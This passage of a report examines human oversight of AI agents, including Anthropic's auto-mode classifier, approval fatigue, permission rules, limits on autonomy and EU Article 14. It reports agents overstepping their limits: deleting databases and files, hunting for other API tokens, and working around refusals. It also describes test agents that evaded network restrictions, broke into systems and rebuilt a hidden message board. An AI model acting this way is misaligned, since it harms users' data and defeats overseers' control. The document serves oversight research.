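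The experiment also leaves out harmless commands, so a classifier that blocked everything would have scored 100 percent. Anthropic's earlier article, *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, provides some of the missing data. In a sample of 10,000 real actions from the company's own staff, an earlier version of the classifier blocked 0.4 percent of the harmless ones, but it missed 17 percent of 52 real cases in which Claude had overstepped what the user wanted. Real overreach may be harder to recognise than a clearly dangerous command.

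Anthropic's comparison of real sessions is weaker evidence. It covers sessions from May and June 2026 that the company's safety systems had flagged for review, and a model graded the harm in each. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly asked for, such as deleting rows from a production database, occurred in 6.3 percent of the sessions with manual approval and 2.4 percent of those in auto mode.

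These are shares of flagged sessions, and the safety systems may not flag manual and auto mode sessions equally often. In an invented example, people run the same number of sessions in each mode, and 63 in each do serious harm. If the systems flag 1,000 manual sessions and 2,625 auto mode sessions, including all the harmful ones, the shares are 6.3 and 2.4 percent, even though auto mode prevented no harm. Users may also choose different modes for different tasks.

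In an independent stress test of auto mode by Ji, Li and colleagues (2026), automatic permission checks missed some overreaching actions when instructions were deliberately ambiguous, according to Yan's *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026).

### Users approve commands but reject plans

Claude Code users approve 97 percent of permission prompts, up from the 93 percent in Anthropic's earlier article. This doesn't by itself mean they are careless, because if one command in 1,000 were harmful, a perfect reviewer would approve 99.9 percent. OpenAI says Auto-review, the automatic reviewer for its coding agent Codex, approves around 99 percent of the actions it checks. The planted commands are much better evidence of inattention than the approval rate.

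However, users reject 39 percent of the plans Claude presents for approval. A plan is written in ordinary language and describes what the user will get, so the user is well placed to judge it. Most rejections are probably corrections rather than safety decisions. That would fit the results of *From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 203 developers. The most common reason for stepping in, mentioned by 65 percent, was that the agent had misunderstood the task or was heading in the wrong direction. Only 34 percent mentioned a risky or destructive command.

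One reason for agents to ask fewer, larger questions is that the developer has more time for each. A developer willing to spend ten minutes a day on approvals can give 200 prompts 3 seconds each, or 10 prompts a minute each, which is long enough to find out what an action would do.

But a plan can't cover what the agent doesn't foresee. Any plan for the PocketOS agent's task would have looked harmless, because the danger arose only when the agent hit a login problem and improvised. Mitchell and colleagues cite research in which experienced developers treated an agent's plan as a "faithful proxy" for what it would do. An agent whose plan was approved at the start therefore needs to ask again when it departs from that plan. Salerno and colleagues cite a study in which 48 participants preferred confirming intermediate steps to confirming only at the end.

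### Prompts that show commands instead of effects

Even a user who reads a prompt carefully may be unable to tell what the command will do. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026) analysed 290 public reports of agents misusing files. In 31 of them, an uninformative prompt contributed to the problem. A command such as "python3 setup.py" looks routine but runs whatever code is in that file. Automatic approval played a part in 80 reports, a few of them among those 31, for instance because the user had switched prompts off to avoid answering hundreds of them. Public reports are not a representative sample, so these counts don't measure how often each problem occurs.

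*When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) tested whether more informative prompts help. In one scenario, the user allows an agent to send only summary totals to an auditor. The agent copies raw invoice rows into a file and later asks to send that file to the auditor. The recipient and file name both look fine, so the user can spot the problem only by knowing where the contents came from.

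Eighty volunteers each judged 12 requests, half of them unsafe, using one of four kinds of prompt:

| What the prompt showed | Unsafe requests approved | Harmless requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 s |
| Exact details of the action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 s |
| Details, the user's original instruction and a full log | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 s |
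| The same facts, plus a statement of their combined effect | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 s |

Most of the improvement came from giving people the facts at all. The statement of the combined effect seemed to help further, but with 20 people per group, the difference from the full log was uncertain. The adjusted difference was 7.9 percentage points in the statement's favor, with a 95 percent interval from 19.7 points better to 3.8 points worse. The statement didn't help when the violation depended on a chain of steps.

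Better prompts take longer to answer. At these speeds, answering 100 short prompts would take 27 minutes and answering 100 prompts with the combined effect would take 55 minutes, so informative prompts are practical mainly when there are few of them. Even with the short description, the volunteers refused 45 percent of the unsafe requests, over three times the share in Anthropic's experiment. One likely reason is that half of their requests were unsafe, which gave them reason to be suspicious. Most real prompts are harmless, which encourages the "cry wolf" effect found with alarms.

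Zhong and colleagues propose letting the agent work first and asking the user afterwards. Their file system, YoloFS, holds all the agent's changes in a temporary area until the user accepts them. After each command, the agent gets a list of the files that changed and can undo the command. The system still prompts the user before certain kinds of access, such as reading a password file, because nobody can undo a leak.

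In 11 tasks given to Claude Code, an ordinary-looking command also did hidden damage. In one, for example, a code checker deleted source files. With YoloFS, the agent noticed and reversed the damage in 8 tasks. In the other 3, it accepted the changes as normal, but they stayed in YoloFS's temporary area, where a user could still reject them. On 112 routine tasks, Claude Code with YoloFS needed 0.4 user decisions per task, compared with 0.9 for ordinary Claude Code, and the two completed about the same share of tasks.

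The test projects had at most 41 lines of code, so the damage was easy to find. In a large project, the final review could become a long list that the user approves without reading. YoloFS also covers only files on the user's computer. It could not have held back the command that deleted PocketOS's database at Railway, but Railway's 48-hour delay works on the same principle.

### Rules written in advance

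Users could decide in advance what an agent may do, rather than answer each prompt. Yan tested this with 113 people who didn't work in software and who supervised an assistant through a simulated day of 18 actions. Their instructions required 11 of the actions. The other 7, such as reading bank transactions or buying a $25 airport lounge pass, went beyond the instructions. One group approved every action. In another, a model allowed some actions and asked the user about the rest. The last group wrote four rules before the day began, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for spending money, sending information, deleting things and reading private data.

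| Who decided | Prompts per person | Overreaching actions blocked |
|---|---|---|
| User, for every action | 18.0 | 59.6% |
| Model, then user for doubtful actions | 10.0 | 53.9% |
| User's own rules, then user where the rule was "ask" | 10.9 | 39.6% |

The rules gave the weakest protection, although only the difference from approving every action was statistically reliable after correction for multiple comparisons. Participants chose "ask" for 114 of the 140 rules, which postponed the decision. Of the 148 overreaching actions that went through in this group, participants had approved 133 when asked. A "never" rule for private data would have blocked two overreaching actions without blocking anything useful, but 23 of 35 people chose "ask" for that rule.

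Some of these approvals may have been sensible. For example, most people in every group let the assistant call the airport to confirm a flight, which goes beyond the instructions but poses little danger. Still, the model had flagged all seven overreaching actions, and its users approved 46 percent of them. Even perfect detection gives limited protection if the system only asks the user for approval.

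Unlike Yan's participants, who postponed too many decisions, developers tend to settle too many at once. According to Anthropic, about half of Claude Code's active command-line users have written a rule that lets some shell commands run without a prompt. Many of these rules allow any Python or Node program, which in practice allows almost anything. A quarter of interactive sessions start with permission prompts bypassed altogether. Narrower rules, such as allowing messages to one recipient, might avoid both problems.

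### How developers decide what to read

Salerno and colleagues interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed another 115, of whom 107 answered the questions about permissions. About 48 percent said they read requests carefully, 34 percent skimmed them and 21 percent approved by default. Seventy-seven percent said they looked harder at requests to write, delete or gain extra privileges, and 64 percent said the same of unexpected requests. These are reasonable shortcuts, but people who rely on them will miss a harmful command that looks routine.

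About a third said they had become less careful over time. One interviewee had worried about permissions at first, but "stopped caring" after many similar requests. Salerno and colleagues therefore warn against software that learns a user's preferences from past approvals. Someone who has clicked "allow" 50 times may have been tired or late for a deadline, in which case the software would make poor decisions permanent.

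Refusals can be ambiguous too. An interviewee rejected several requests from Codex, which then stopped asking but continued the task another way. The interviewee couldn't tell whether the new approach complied with the earlier refusals. A prompt could avoid this by offering separate answers for "don't run this command" and "don't try to do this at all".

Developers who reviewed an agent's code carefully did not seem to be much more careful about approving its actions. In the survey by Wu and colleagues, 61 percent of those who carefully reviewed most or all of the code often approved at least one kind of action without close review, compared with 67 percent of other developers, and the difference was not statistically significant. Knowing about the risks did not seem to help either. Among developers who knew of a security or privacy incident or worrying practice involving agents, 70 percent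 often approved actions without close review, compared with 43 percent of those who didn't. This link remained after the researchers adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents, which matters because heavy users may both hear of more incidents and approve more actions.

Developers who inspected diffs (line-by-line lists of changes) were less likely to approve destructive commands or requests for sensitive files. This may only mean that careful people inspect diffs, but it is consistent with the argument for showing users the effects of a command instead of the command itself.

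### Keeping the overseer able to oversee

*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* argues that better approval prompts will not be enough, because supervising agents weakens the skills needed to supervise them. Mitchell and colleagues summarise this as "oversight degrades the overseer". Bainbridge made the same argument about fading skills in earlier automated systems.

The paper also describes a possible feedback loop. Developers of AI models often use people's approval as a training signal. If tired users approve output that sounds confident and is easy to skim, training will reward models for producing more of it, and users will then scrutinise the models even less. Each step is plausible, but the paper doesn't demonstrate the whole loop in a deployed agent.

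Its proposals are partly for companies that build agents and partly for organisations that use them:

- **Friction at important moments.** Users record their own view before they get the agent's recommendation, or say what assumption their approval rests on.
- **Fewer decisions.** The agent groups related changes into one review, and software checks whatever needs no human judgement.
- **Tests of the overseer.** The organisation plants known errors, called canaries, and monitors whether people spend less time on each review.
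- **Practice.** People regularly do the underlying work without AI and learn to recognise when their attention is slipping.
- **Workload.** They take enforced breaks, rotate between tasks and share the supervision of long or risky jobs.
- **Roles.** The person who approves an action should have the expertise to judge it and should not benefit from approving it.

Anthropic's experiment was in effect a canary test, and any company could run a similar one on its staff. Canaries might also improve attention directly, since people detect frequent signals more reliably than rare ones. But Mitchell and colleagues acknowledge that such monitoring is workplace surveillance, and that managers could misuse the results to judge performance. Early evidence also suggests that users may dislike systems designed to stop them relying on AI too much.

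The paper collects ideas, many from research on other kinds of automation, and doesn't test them together on people who supervise agents. Several also depend on an employer having spare staff, and someone like Summer Yue, supervising an agent alone from a phone, has nobody to rotate with.

Mitchell and colleagues consider the objection that people will adapt to agents as they did to search engines. They reply that a search engine gives people results to evaluate, whereas an agent takes actions that people must authorise while the work is under way. The developers who became less careful with experience give this reply some support. Mitchell and colleagues also consider the objection that better-aligned models will make oversight unnecessary, and answer that this depends on advances nobody has yet demonstrated.

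### The case for automatic review

Supporters of automatic review argue that if people approve nearly everything, software should make most of the decisions. Auto mode became the default for new Claude Code sessions on Anthropic's individual and team plans on 14 August 2026, and the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026) says that later releases start in it on every plan. With OpenAI's Auto-review, Codex stops for human approval about 200 times less often than in manual mode.

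According to Anthropic's earlier article, auto mode lets the agent read files and edit the current project freely. Other actions usually go to a fast filter that leans towards blocking. If the filter flags an action, the model reasons through it more carefully before deciding. The model receives the user's messages and the agent's commands but not the agent's explanations, so those explanations can't lead it to approve an action.

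Adding the second stage, like raising an alarm threshold, reduces false alarms but increases misses. The fast filter alone missed 6.6 percent of the real overreaching actions and blocked 8.5 percent of harmless ones, while the full process missed 17 percent and blocked 0.4 percent. If 10 of 10,000 actions were dangerous, the filter alone would stop about 9 of them along with 849 harmless actions, and the full process would stop about 8 along with 40. Anthropic accepted more misses to avoid hundreds of interruptions. The miss rates are based on only 52 cases.

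In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier recognised the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had agreed to it. For example, a user might have asked the agent to "clean up" some proposed changes without meaning it to overwrite the project's history. The user knows what they meant, so this would be a good moment to ask them. The question would have to state the consequence plainly, because a prompt that showed only the command might get another automatic "yes".

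Some of the default rules would cover what happened at PocketOS. They block an agent that starts searching files for other API tokens after a login error. The monitor built by Hossain and colleagues gives separate evidence that automatic checks can work. In simulated attacks on two small AI models, it cut runs with unsafe actions from 52 to 6 out of 120 for one model and from 58 to 7 out of 120 for the other. With the monitor, each model completed four fewer of its 120 harmless tasks.

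Automatic review may also help against prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in something the agent reads, such as a web page. Anthropic commissioned a test in which none of 720 attempts succeeded against three of its models in auto mode. The testers had optimised the attacks against an older Claude model, so attacks aimed at the newer ones might succeed more often. In his comment on the announcement, *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), Willison agrees that auto mode is better than constant prompts but asks for more independent confirmation. He doubts that any classifier could catch a malicious software package whose instructions look like an ordinary step in running tests. He would rather keep agents away from data and tools that could cause harm.

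When the classifier blocks an action, Claude usually looks for a safer way to continue. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in one session, Claude Code goes back to manual approval. This is a sensible limit on an agent that keeps trying risky actions, but it hands decisions to the user just when the agent is behaving unusually. By then, the user may have gone hours without reviewing anything, like the control-room operators Bainbridge described. Anthropic's figures don't show how well people answer these prompts. A list of the blocked actions and the reason for each block would at least give the user a starting point.

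Anthropic still recommends that users review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves. If the prompts for those reviews look like every other prompt, Anthropic's own experiment gives little reason to expect users to catch a dangerous change.

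## Should autonomy be limited so that people can still intervene?

Better alarms, prompts and training are all attempts to make people faster or more careful. Another approach is to restrict the automated system, so that an ordinary person has time to step in. The argument for doing this has four steps:

1. Some failures will surprise the people who designed the system.
2. A person who can intervene reduces the harm from such failures.
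3. Beyond some speed or scope of action, no person can intervene in time.
4. Autonomy should therefore stay below that point.

Most engineers would agree that designers miss some failures. It is harder to show that human intervention usually helps, and even if it does, limiting autonomy may do more harm than good.

### Failures that nobody foresaw

*Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026) describes how, between May and July 2026, AI agents in OpenAI's internal tests got around network restrictions and exchanged messages between runs that were supposed to be separate. They also broke into parts of the systems of OpenAI and Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Engineers saw some of the unauthorised traffic in May but did not understand its significance until an audit in July. OpenAI wiped the message board the agents had been using, but the agents built a new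 one within days of the tests restarting.

The engineers in this case had weeks to act and could have stopped the tests at any time, but they did not recognise the problem. A limit on autonomy that gives people more time will not help much in such a case unless it also makes the problem easier to recognise.

A limit on outcomes can stop some failures without human intervention, even if nobody foresaw the cause. A working position limit would have done so at Knight Capital.

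### Do people help when automation fails?

Human intervention has a mixed record. A Lion Air crew saved their aircraft from a fault that destroyed it the next day, but the operators at Three Mile Island turned down the emergency cooling that would have protected the reactor. Gaube and colleagues say that an overseer needs enough understanding to recognise a problem and enough control to act on it. Without these, oversight can create an illusion of control, in which people are responsible for preventing harm but unable to do so.

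For more systematic evidence, researchers often turn to a 2014 meta-analysis by Linda Onnasch and colleagues, which combined 18 experiments comparing degrees of automation. A system can automate up to four stages of a task: gathering information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out. A hospital system, for example, might flag abnormal symptoms, suggest a diagnosis, recommend a treatment and deliver the drug through a pump. The degree of automation is higher if the system handles later stages or does more of the work within a stage.

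Few of the original studies reported how large their effects were, so Onnasch and colleagues ranked the conditions in each experiment by degree of automation and by result, then measured how well the two rankings agreed. Their measure, Kendall's tau, is 1 if more automation always went with a higher result, −1 if it always went with a lower one, and 0 if there was no consistent pattern.

| Outcome | Experiments | Average tau |
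|---|---|---|
| Performance while the automation works | 16 | +0.51 |
| Performance after the automation fails | 9 | −0.34 |
| Situation awareness | 11 | −0.29 |
| Workload, as people rated it | 12 | −0.24 |

More automation tended to improve routine work but worsen recovery from failures. The researchers call this pattern the lumberjack effect, because taller trees fall farther. Workload also fell with more automation, but the drop narrowly missed statistical significance.

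Six of the experiments compared systems that only analysed information with systems that also chose an action. The average tau in these experiments was +0.68 for routine performance and −0.90 for performance after a failure. Onnasch and colleagues concluded that if recovery from failures is a serious concern, people should keep some role in choosing and carrying out actions. They found no support for the popular advice that a medium level of automation is best, because each increase seemed to bring some extra risk.

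The −0.90 is the most striking number in the meta-analysis and also one of the least well supported. The study-by-study results suggest that only two of the six experiments measured performance after a failure, and two of the meta-analysis's authors co-wrote both. Tau also measures how consistent a pattern is, not how large, so −0.90 doesn't mean that people did 90 percent worse. Most of the participants were students. The experiments tested recovery from automation that had stopped working completely, which is closer to Air France 447's autopilot than to the software on the 737 MAX, which kept acting.

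Jamieson and Skraaning doubt that results like these can predict performance in complex workplaces. They argue that simple and complex systems differ in kind, and that designers should develop principles by observing real settings. Wickens (2017), in *Automation Stages & Levels, 20 Years After*, defends the trade-off against another critic, David Kaber, and argues that refining the model can address some of Kaber's concerns. Findings on driving are also inconsistent. Vasta and Biondi (2025), in *Effect of Partially Automated Driving on Mental Workload, Visual Behavior and Engagement*, note that partly automated driving made drivers look away from the road much more in some studies but not in others.

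People often seem to recover worse from failures of more capable automation, though this may not happen in every workplace or by a predictable amount. If this is because choosing actions keeps people informed, then approving an agent's choices may not keep them informed enough, since a user who clicks "allow" on a command the agent wrote has chosen very little.

### How fast is too fast?

Some failures happen too fast for a person to intervene, as when a car has one second to avoid a vehicle cutting in. But there is no single speed above which people can't help. Nobody could have checked Knight's trades one by one, but a person who stopped the router after five minutes could have prevented most of the loss. PocketOS's agent sent only one command, which nobody could have stopped afterwards.

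Human control depends on whether a person can act before the harm becomes irreversible. Rosenbacke and colleagues similarly define control as the capacity to step in "while intervention can still alter the outcome". If a decision can't be reversed, a person has control only before the system carries it out.

This suggests that limits should restrict how quickly a system can cause harm rather than how quickly it works. For example, an agent can safely write code very fast in a copy of a project that nobody else uses, but it needs much tighter limits on when that code reaches customers.

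### What a limit costs

Even if a person could prevent some harm, it doesn't follow that the system should wait for them. Suppose that a limit costs *b* on each task, that a failure happens in a share *p* of tasks and costs *d*, and that the person catches a share *e* of failures. Ignoring any other effects, the limit is worthwhile if

*p* × *e* × *d* > *b*.

For instance, an approval prompt might take one minute, and a failure might take 30 hours (1,800 minutes) to repair. A prompt on every task would then save time if more than one task in 1,800 went wrong and the user caught every failure. If the user caught only 13.6 percent of failures, as the testers in Anthropic's experiment did, more than about one task in 245 would have to go wrong for the prompts to save time.

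The agent could instead ask only before irreversible actions, which made up 0.8 percent of the actions in Anthropic's sample. This would reduce the number of prompts by a factor of 125. If all the serious failures were among those actions, the prompts would be worthwhile even with an inattentive user, as long as more than about one action in 30,600 caused a serious failure. Users might also pay more attention to rarer prompts, which would strengthen the case. The repair time is invented, but the example shows why requiring approval only for irreversible actions can be worthwhile even when requiring it for every action is not.

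### Five kinds of limit

People who call for "less autonomy" may have quite different restrictions in mind:

| Limit on | Example | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Speed | An agent deletes at most 10 files a second | A single command can do all the damage |
| Scope | An agent can read email but not delete it | Many useful tasks need wider access |
| Irreversible actions | A deletion takes effect after 48 hours | Somebody has to notice in time |
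| Running time | An agent stops and reports after 20 minutes | The damage may happen in the first few seconds |
| Conditions of use | A car drives itself only on motorways in good weather | The system may not detect that conditions have changed |

A speed limit works well when damage builds up gradually. The agent that reportedly deleted 48,218 files in 103 seconds would have needed 80 minutes under a limit of 10 files a second. A user who stopped it after 30 seconds would have lost 300 files instead of about 14,000. The limit would have to count files rather than commands, since one command can delete a whole folder.

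Limits on what an AI agent can do work without the user having to react. Read-only access, for example, would have protected Summer Yue's inbox. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (Nannini, Smith and colleagues, 2026) recommends enforcing such limits outside the model, because training can teach a model to evade oversight even when its instructions forbid it.

Limits on running time work better for slow mistakes than for fast ones. An agent that has misunderstood its task can waste hours, and a regular report gives the user a chance to correct it. But the user has not been following the work, and a short report may leave out what went wrong.

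Conditions of use are often the easiest limits to write down and to get around. The Army's rule of keeping Patriot launchers on standby failed because one order could both prepare a launcher and release its missile. Such a limit is more reliable if the system itself enforces it and shows people when it no longer applies.

People can also limit a system's autonomy briefly, without shutting it down. Herrmann (2026), in *Intervenability as a Design Requirement for Autonomy and Oversight within Human-Centered AI*, describes a car that is parking itself when its driver sees small children approaching. The driver could pause the car until they have passed. If the problem were a tree, the driver could steer for a moment or tell the car to keep a greater distance this time. After each of these interventions, the automation resumes by itself, so the driver doesn't have to remember to switch it back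 on. Herrmann adds that if users have to step in routinely, the company should reconfigure or replace the system.

Nannini and colleagues propose something similar for agents. If one action needs approval, the software would hold that action and any that depend on its result, while the agent continues with the rest. Waiting for approval then delays less of the work, so companies have less reason to remove the check.

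### The rival answer: don't rely on a fast human

The other response to fast failures is to let the system act quickly but design it to fall back to a safe state without human help. Nuclear regulators already require something like this when they bar designers from relying on operators to act in the first minutes of an accident.

After early tests of its self-driving cars, Google also gave up on handing control to a driver in an emergency, and set out to build cars that would never need a driver to take over. In 2012, it lent Lexus SUVs to employees for the motorway part of their commute. It told them to pay attention the whole time and be ready to take over at any moment, and they knew that cameras were recording them. One employee turned round to search the back seat for a laptop while the car was travelling at about 105 km/h. John Krafcik, who later ran Google's self-driving company, Waymo,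 said that others had napped or put on makeup.

Waymo's robotaxis have no driver, but people can help them remotely. When it is unclear how to proceed, for example around a blocked street, the car can send a question to a remote assistant, who looks at its camera images and answers or suggests a path. The car still steers itself and can reject the suggestion. It also has to stay safe while it waits, so a slow answer should delay the trip rather than cause a crash.

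A power cut in San Francisco on 20 December 2025 affected about 130,000 homes and businesses and put many traffic lights out of action. Waymo's cars treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, but they sometimes sent a request for a human assistant to confirm that it was safe to go. Waymo said that its cars crossed more than 7,000 dark junctions that day, but that so many requests came in at once that a backlog formed. Some cars stood still in the road and added to the congestion, and Waymo suspended the service until the next day.

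Such a backlog can grow quickly. If ten assistants each answer two requests a minute but 30 requests arrive every minute, 100 cars will be waiting after ten minutes, and the next car to ask will wait five minutes. The average workload is a poor guide to such a day, because the same event makes every car ask for help at the same time. Stopping one car is usually a safe fallback, but stopping many can block a city's streets, including for ambulances and fire engines. The trading firms that all paused during the 2010 crash had a similar effect on the market.

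Waymo responded by giving its cars information about power cuts so that they could cross dark junctions more decisively, with fewer human checks. This makes sense if the cars were right to go in nearly all the cases that people checked, but human assistants will catch fewer of the mistakes.

Waymo's safety record is the best evidence for this approach. By the company's own analysis, its cars drove about 96 million miles without a human driver up to June 2025, with 91 percent fewer crashes causing serious injury or death than average human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same cities. American drivers have a little over one fatal crash per 100 million miles, so that distance is too short for a reliable comparison of deaths alone. The record covers only the places and conditions that Waymo chose, so it reflects limits on use as well as the quality of the driving.

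The comparison shows that a system can be much safer than people without relying on a person to react within seconds, though it doesn't show how Waymo's cars would have done with a driver ready to take over. Waymo needed years of testing, expensive sensors and backup hardware to reach that level of safety, so a company that simply removes the driver has not adopted the same solution.

### Who wants limits, and who doesn't

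Margaret Mitchell, who co-wrote the paper on how supervising agents weakens people's skills, took a firmer position earlier with three colleagues in *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed* (2025). They argue that the risks to people grow as users hand over more control. They would rule out agents that can write and run new code without constraints set by people, and prefer systems that leave people some control.

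One of their examples is from 1980, when American computers indicated that more than 2,000 Soviet missiles were on their way. Bomber crews prepared for war, but staff checked the alert against other warning systems and found that it was false. This is good evidence for keeping people in charge of irreversible decisions. But the staff succeeded because they had independent evidence and enough time to look at it, and the Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado had little of either.

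The 2026 Singapore Consensus, which had more than 100 contributors from 13 countries, takes a middle position. Its companion report on agents says that people can't approve every action in a long task and recommends human decisions at defined intervention points. Developers and users would choose these points based on an action's risk, sensitivity and reversibility. Singapore's own guidance lists four triggers: high-stakes decisions, irreversible actions, unusual behaviour by the agent, and boundaries set by the user.

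The report also says that people must be able to pause, redirect and stop an agent, and reverse its actions, using controls that the agent cannot tamper with. Software might respond gradually, first slowing the agent's use of tools, then cutting it off from sensitive resources, and shutting it down only if the problem is serious. These proposals allow automatic review of routine commands, with people deciding the most important cases.

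The report would let agents earn more autonomy by performing reliably. This is reasonable for common mistakes but protects poorly against rare ones. If an agent completes *n* similar tasks without a failure, we can be 95 percent confident only that its failure rate is below about 3/*n*. After 1,000 tasks without a failure, it might still fail about once in 333. This bound also assumes that future tasks resemble past ones, but Yue's agent had worked well for weeks on a small test inbox before it began deleting her real email.

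One of the two main objections to limiting autonomy is that limits give up safety gains. If Waymo's cars do prevent nine in ten serious crashes, keeping them off the road until a person could supervise every manoeuvre would leave more people injured. This is a strong objection to a general limit, but it applies only where the automation has a good record in the relevant conditions. Few AI agents have a record comparable to Waymo's, and making an agent wait a day before deleting a database would rarely injure anyone.

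The other objection is competition. A company that adds pauses may lose customers to one that does not, and a country may fear falling behind its rivals. Rosenbacke and colleagues describe this problem in frontier AI development, where each laboratory can slow its own work but not anyone else's. They ask companies for disclosure rather than a slowdown. As a first step, each would publish who has the authority to stop a system, whether anyone has tested that authority, and how long it takes to build systems compared with checking them.

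When a firm could lose business to competitors by adopting a limit alone, there is good reason to make the limit a common rule. Price bands apply to every trader in a stock, so no firm loses business by respecting them. Other limits burden a company so little that it can adopt them alone. Railway added its 48-hour delay within days of the PocketOS deletion, without waiting for a law or for its competitors.

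### What Article 14 requires

The European Union has made human oversight a legal requirement for some AI systems. Article 14 of its AI Act covers "high-risk" systems, such as those that screen job applicants. Developers must design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. According to the European Commission's *Article 14* page, the people assigned to this must be able, as far as is appropriate and proportionate, to:

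- understand what the system can and can't do, and monitor it for anomalies;
- stay aware that people tend to rely too much on such systems;
- interpret its output correctly;
- decide not to use it, or override or reverse its output;
- intervene, or stop it with a button or similar procedure that brings it to a safe halt.

The article sets no minimum time for any of this. It requires only that oversight match the system's risks, level of autonomy and context of use. The main exception is remote biometric identification, such as face recognition, where two qualified people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it. This rule has exemptions for policing and border control.

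Article 14 was due to take effect on 2 August 2026, but the EU postponed it that July. The amending law, the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), attributes the delay to the late arrival of technical standards and of the national bodies that will check compliance. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026), a law firm's summary, lists the new dates. The high-risk rules, including Article 14, will apply from 2 December 2027 to systems classed as high-risk because of their use, such as recruitment, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in certain regulated products. A recruitment system already on the market before the 2027 date will be covered only if its developer substantially modifies it afterwards. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030.

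Even then, many of the systems in the earlier cases would fall outside Article 14. Cars and aircraft have their own EU safety laws, and the Act excludes military systems. The Act doesn't mention agents as a category, so whether an agent is high-risk depends on what it does. Nannini and colleagues classify an agent that ranks job applicants as high-risk, but not an ordinary coding agent, so an agent like the one that deleted PocketOS's database would probably be exempt.

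### Why lawyers doubt that it fits agents

The lawyers Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt (2026) argue in *Regulating AI Agents* that Article 14 relies on people being able to understand what a system is doing in real time and to halt or reverse it. This is hard to achieve with agents, which may act too fast, at too large a scale, or through other agents. They also doubt two standard tools, kill switches and rollbacks. Somebody has to specify in advance what should trigger a kill switch, which is difficult if the agent works in new situations. A rollback needs a safe earlier state to return to, which may not exist after an irreversible action.

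The point about rollbacks is persuasive, since no software can recall a payment that the recipient has already spent. The point about kill switches goes too far. A person can press a stop button without having predicted the failure. An automatic switch doesn't need a complete list of causes either, because it can respond to a symptom such as a sudden rise in deletions, though it will miss failures that look normal.

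Gardhouse and colleagues also find a gap between designing oversight and carrying it out. Developers must build in oversight measures or tell the organisations that use the system which measures to adopt. Those organisations must appoint competent people, monitor the system and suspend it if serious risks arise. But Gardhouse and colleagues think the general duty to follow the developer's instructions may not oblige those organisations to set up complex oversight. A company could buy an agent with a well-designed stop control and have nobody available to use it at night.

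Nannini and colleagues are more hopeful that developers can make Article 14 work. In their reading, reviewing an agent's actions afterwards is not enough if an irreversible action would leave an unacceptable risk to health, safety or fundamental rights. The developer would also need safeguards that work at the time, such as confirmation before the action, a way to undo it where possible, or boundaries the user can adjust. They also argue that a high-risk agent can't meet the Act's requirements if its behaviour drifts in ways its developer can't trace. They described this as the current legal position in April 2026, but the postponement gives most developers until at least December 2027 to solve the problem.
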